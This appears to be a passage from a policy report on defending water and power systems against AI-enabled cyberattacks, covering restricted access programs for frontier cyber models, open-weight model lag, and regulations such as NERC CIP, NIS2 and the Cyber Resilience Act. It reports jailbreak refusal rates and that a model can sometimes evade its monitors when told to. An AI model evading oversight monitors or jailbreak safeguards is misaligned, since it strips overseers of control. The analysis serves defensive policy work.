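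Some automatic actions are safe enough if the process can run without what they cut off. Software could cut the town's outside connection at the first sign of trouble, because the PLC would keep filling the tank. A daily false alarm would be a nuisance for the engineer but wouldn't affect the water. A power company that needs its radio links to keep a generator running couldn't do the same. Owners should find out which connections their process needs before an attack. An isolation plan is one of eight principles for connecting industrial equipment that NCSC and its partners published in January 2026.

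The NCSC appears to favor introducing AI gradually in its national Cyber Shield program. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, AI will first find weaknesses and threats, then fix some of them, and only later contain intrusions, with each system's owner in control.

### Small water utilities

A small waterworks may have two or three employees, none of whom works on security. Much of the best advice is written for sites with more staff. Ginter says the January principles were designed for medium-sized and large sites, and the NCSC expects organizations with old technology and few resources to fall behind in using AI for defense, which would make them more attractive targets.

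Monitoring a network around the clock is expensive for a small town. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. At an assumed $100,000 per employee, that would cost $420,000 a year, or $140 per household in a town of 3,000 households. If fifty such towns shared the team, the annual cost would fall below $3 per household. But attackers hit more than 30 Minnesota water systems within two days in July, and a team that size couldn't help thirty towns at once.

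Security Management's *5 Critical Controls for Industrial System Cybersecurity* (2024) recommends the SANS controls as a starting point for smaller utilities that feel overwhelmed. A utility that can't afford all five should probably begin with measures that need little upkeep: disconnecting controllers from the internet, replacing default passwords, keeping an offline copy of each PLC's program, and fitting floats and hand switches where a failure would hurt people most. Together these would have prevented or shortened many of the water incidents of 2026, and they would help against an attacker with a zero-day.

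The utility may still need help finding all its connections, because contractors often install the equipment and keep remote access to it. The US agencies advise owners to share their warning with those contractors and ask them to take the recommended steps. For a town without security staff, this may be the most practical advice in the document. But an attacker who breaks into a contractor serving fifty towns could reach the systems of all of them, so the town should ask how the contractor protects its own computers.

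## Who should have access to the strongest models, and what do the rules require?

A contractor that maintains pumps for fifty towns could use a strong AI model to look for flaws in its remote access software, and an attacker could use the same model to look for the same flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by reserving their strongest cyber capabilities for users they have vetted. This can only work for a while, because other developers keep catching up and some of them let anyone download their models.

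### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software. Anthropic named 11 outside partners at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. None of the named partners was a power company, a water utility or a company that mainly makes industrial controllers.

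By May 22, according to Anthropic, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, but their developers had patched only 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without seeing the details.

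Repairs are still far behind reports. Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects by November 2, of which developers had patched 629, or about 12%. The true repair rate is probably somewhat higher, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and some may be false alarms. But a flaw counts as patched once the project releases a fix, and a plant may install that fix months later or never.

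Anthropic now publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding so that anyone can check that the details haven't been altered when they come out. This only partly answers Schneier, because outsiders still can't examine the unpublished findings, and the figures don't cover what partners found in their own products.

OpenAI has a similar program for open-source software, run with the security firm Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the program has identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches. Developers have accepted 458 of those patches, equal to about 24% of the issues, which is twice Anthropic's share. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a project can accept a patch before releasing it, but they suggest that a report is more useful if it comes with a tested repair. Anthropic has also moved toward supporting repairs. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity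 capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organizations that patch open-source software or automate parts of that work.

### Have industrial companies joined?

Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* complained that Glasswing lacked organizations with expertise in industrial systems. The company argued that finding flaws in these systems often requires the physical hardware and an understanding of what it controls. Nozomi sells that expertise, but its point is reasonable because a browser maker has no particular reason to examine a pump controller.

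The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organizations in June, some of them in power and water. Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any make controllers. CX Today's *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* reported that Nozomi joined in July, and Dragos has also joined. Both companies said they would use the models to look for flaws in their own products, which mostly monitor industrial networks. That is worth doing, but searching those products won't find flaws in the controllers they monitor.

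Industrial software can also benefit without an industrial partner. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes a serious memory error in open62541, a free implementation of OPC UA, a protocol that equipment from different makers uses to exchange data. A fix can eventually reach every product that contains the code, if the makers of those products pass it on.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for dangerous cyber capabilities. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

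- With tools but without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

OpenAI says it worries that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. However, neither condition for a Critical rating requires any knowledge of pumps or turbines. The rating means that an intruder with the model may get through a plant's computer networks much more easily, but it gives little evidence about whether the intruder could then wreck a machine.

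On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. In tests led by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a web file let it run commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. In another test, on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it found and used two unreported flaws.

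This is strong evidence for the first condition, although the condition requires "many" systems and OpenAI described few besides a browser and an operating system. The evidence for the second condition became much stronger after the rating, when the model broke into AISI's Zero Energy network.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. It restarted a large training run on August 28 and released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. Whether this counts as a halt is debatable. OpenAI wrote the standard, judged that it had met it, and did not need anyone outside the company to agree. Under the framework, an internal group advises on such decisions, OpenAI's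 leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

### Safeguards and vetted users

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful requests and runs separate classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse. It applies stricter rules for the model to accounts that seem risky. A monitor also checks the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task if the model appears to be doing something unauthorized.

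Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker could still get past the refusals. If ten jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one worked. The attacker would also have to get past the classifiers, and repeated attempts might draw attention to the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to try.

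People who do security work can apply to use OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions through its Daybreak program. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security research. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use of the models and requires them to make legal commitments about that use. On a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, the special model in Red complied 95% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Blue.

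At first, only a small group of testers could use all of Astra's cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name those organizations.

Anthropic introduced its own access tiers in October. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), most infrastructure operators belong in the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers tasks such as investigating incidents and confirming flaws. The highest, Specialized Access, is for teams that have permission to test systems such as power grids by attacking them. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government and moved existing Glasswing members into it. In every tier, Anthropic's rules forbid causing physical damage.

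### Could the town get access?

The imaginary town could apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The town would have to secure its accounts first, and from December 15 it would also need a login method that resists phishing. If the town relies on a contractor, the contractor would need separate approval before using the model on its customers' systems.

OpenAI is also trying to reach small operators. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion over six months to subsidized access, training and technical support. Water and grid operators are among those that get priority, and one pilot will train staff from water systems and local governments.

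The training may help a small waterworks more than access to the model. Its two or three employees don't have the source code of their PLC, and they couldn't write a patch if an AI system found a flaw in it. They need someone to find a forgotten modem and fit a second float switch. The model would be more useful to the company that makes the PLC, because one patch from the manufacturer could protect hundreds of towns. If places in these programs are scarce, makers of controllers and shared components should probably get them before most operators.

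The subsidy also serves the interests of OpenAI, which sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. A utility that builds its defenses around subsidized access will have to cover the cost itself when the subsidy ends.

### Who decides?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company without access may lose customers to a rival that has it, even if its own staff are just as good.

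Governments can also decide who has access. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that this cut off defenders in partner countries. The next day, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. This affected even the US National Security Agency, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). About 100 organizations regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, and the government lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30.

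The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but a plant can't plan its defenses around a tool that could suddenly become unavailable. This is one of the better arguments for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a utility already has. The utility can also use its copy to study drawings of the plant without sending them to another company.

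Attackers get the same advantages from an openly released model. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer can't monitor its use, ban a user or improve the safeguards on existing copies, and a capable user can remove those safeguards. Open release also can't be undone, whereas a developer that has been too strict can give more people access later. For models at the Critical level, a temporary restriction is therefore the better choice, provided that defenders use the time to prepare.

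### How much time does restriction buy?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

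If the same lag holds, open-weight models should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, between March and June. The NCSC also expects comparable open-weight models during 2027. But AISI warns that its measurement doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that began with Mythos Preview. The same lag implies that an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview by about November 2026, so testing the newest open-weight models against Mythos Preview would show whether the estimate still holds.

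Price won't deter many attackers. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

A browser maker can find and fix many flaws in four to seven months, but a plant that shuts down once a year may need about eight months just to install one update. Even if the controller's maker had released a fix on the day Astra came out, many such plants would still be waiting to install it when an equivalent open-weight model arrived. Restricting access therefore helps industry mainly if plant owners use the time for quicker measures, such as disconnecting controllers from the internet.

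### What the law requires

Access programs are voluntary for defenders, but several laws and standards are mandatory. American electricity companies must follow the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP) standards. The main federal law on security planning for American water systems is America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive covers operators of essential services, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that make or sell products with digital parts.

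| Rule | Who has to follow it | Flaws nobody has reported yet | Products that no longer get updates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Mainly owners and operators of the high-voltage grid and larger power plants | No duty to search for them, but network protections apply | The patching rule covers only devices with a source of patches | In force, with added monitoring duties from 2028 |
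| US water law | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Covered only through a general risk assessment | Left to the same assessment | In force |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organizations in sectors such as energy and water | A general duty to manage risk | Left to the operator's judgment | In force through national laws, which many countries adopted late |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers and sellers of digital products in the EU | Makers must report a flaw once they learn that attackers are exploiting it | Support for at least five years in most cases, for products sold from December 2027 | Reporting duties in force; most others start on December 11, 2027 |

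Of the four, NERC CIP gives operators the most specific requirements. A company has to check for new security patches for its more important systems at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. A company can therefore take 70 days and still comply, almost three times the 2025 median of 24 days for a public exploit to appear. Allowing a plan instead of a patch is sensible for equipment that can't stop, but a flaw may then stay open much longer than 70 days. Regulators can fine a company more than $1 million a day for a violation.

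From 2028, some grid operators will also have to monitor traffic inside their protected networks. This could protect against unknown flaws better than any patching deadline, since monitoring may reveal an unusual command even when the exploit behind it is new.

American water law is much weaker. A 2018 law requires utilities to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare an emergency plan every five years, but it doesn't tell them which protections to install. Systems serving up to 49,999 people had to certify their latest assessments by June 30, 2026, and the wave of attacks on water systems came the next month. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to have states check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and two water associations sued, a court put the policy on hold, and the agency withdrew it.

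NIS2 requires operators to manage supply-chain risks, have a process for handling vulnerabilities, and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. It sets no deadline for patches. Countries have been slow to apply the directive. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline for passing national laws, the European Commission formally warned 19 member states that they had not finished doing so. The directive also leaves out most small businesses, so a French butcher whose freezer overheated in October probably had no duties under it.

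The Cyber Resilience Act puts the responsibility on manufacturers instead. Its reporting duties start on September 11, 2026 (TNW, 2026). A manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The duty covers products already on the market, so it would apply to the maker of an old industrial router if attackers used PHP2Shell against the router. It would not apply to most of the flaws Forescout found in network software unless someone exploited them.

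From December 2027, makers will also have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and repair new ones throughout a support period. Five years of support is much better than none, but plants often keep equipment for 10 to 15 years. Under the law, makers have to consider how long customers expect to use a product, so some controllers should get longer support. The design and repair duties mostly don't apply to products sold before December 2027, which include nearly everything in plants today. If a maker goes out of business, it has to notify the authorities and, where possible, its customers, but nobody has to take over the repairs.

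### Should operators face a deadline?

Booz Allen wants enforceable deadlines, set for each sector, for infrastructure operators to show they are ready for AI-enabled attacks. Legal deadlines would bring the company customers. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that the company made the proposal while launching a product that misleads attacking AI agents.

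There is still a good case for some deadlines. Securin could still find hundreds of exposed Rockwell controllers four months after the Minnesota attacks, although their owners had received plenty of advice. Regulators can set deadlines and still allow for equipment that has to keep running, as they have in the electricity rules.

Readiness for AI attacks is poorly suited to certification, though, because attackers' models change so quickly. If a plant had passed a test against the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview, its certificate would have been out of date by May, when a newer version completed AISI's industrial range.

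Deadlines would work better for measures that don't depend on the attacker's model. A regulator could require every waterworks to take its controllers off the open internet, replace default passwords and show that its staff can run the pumps by hand for a day. It could check remotely for exposed controllers, using the same internet scanning services that attackers use. Small towns would need money and technicians to comply. Without them, a town with two employees might complete the paperwork but leave its modem connected. The failure of the 2023 water policy suggests that Congress would have to give the regulator clear authority first.
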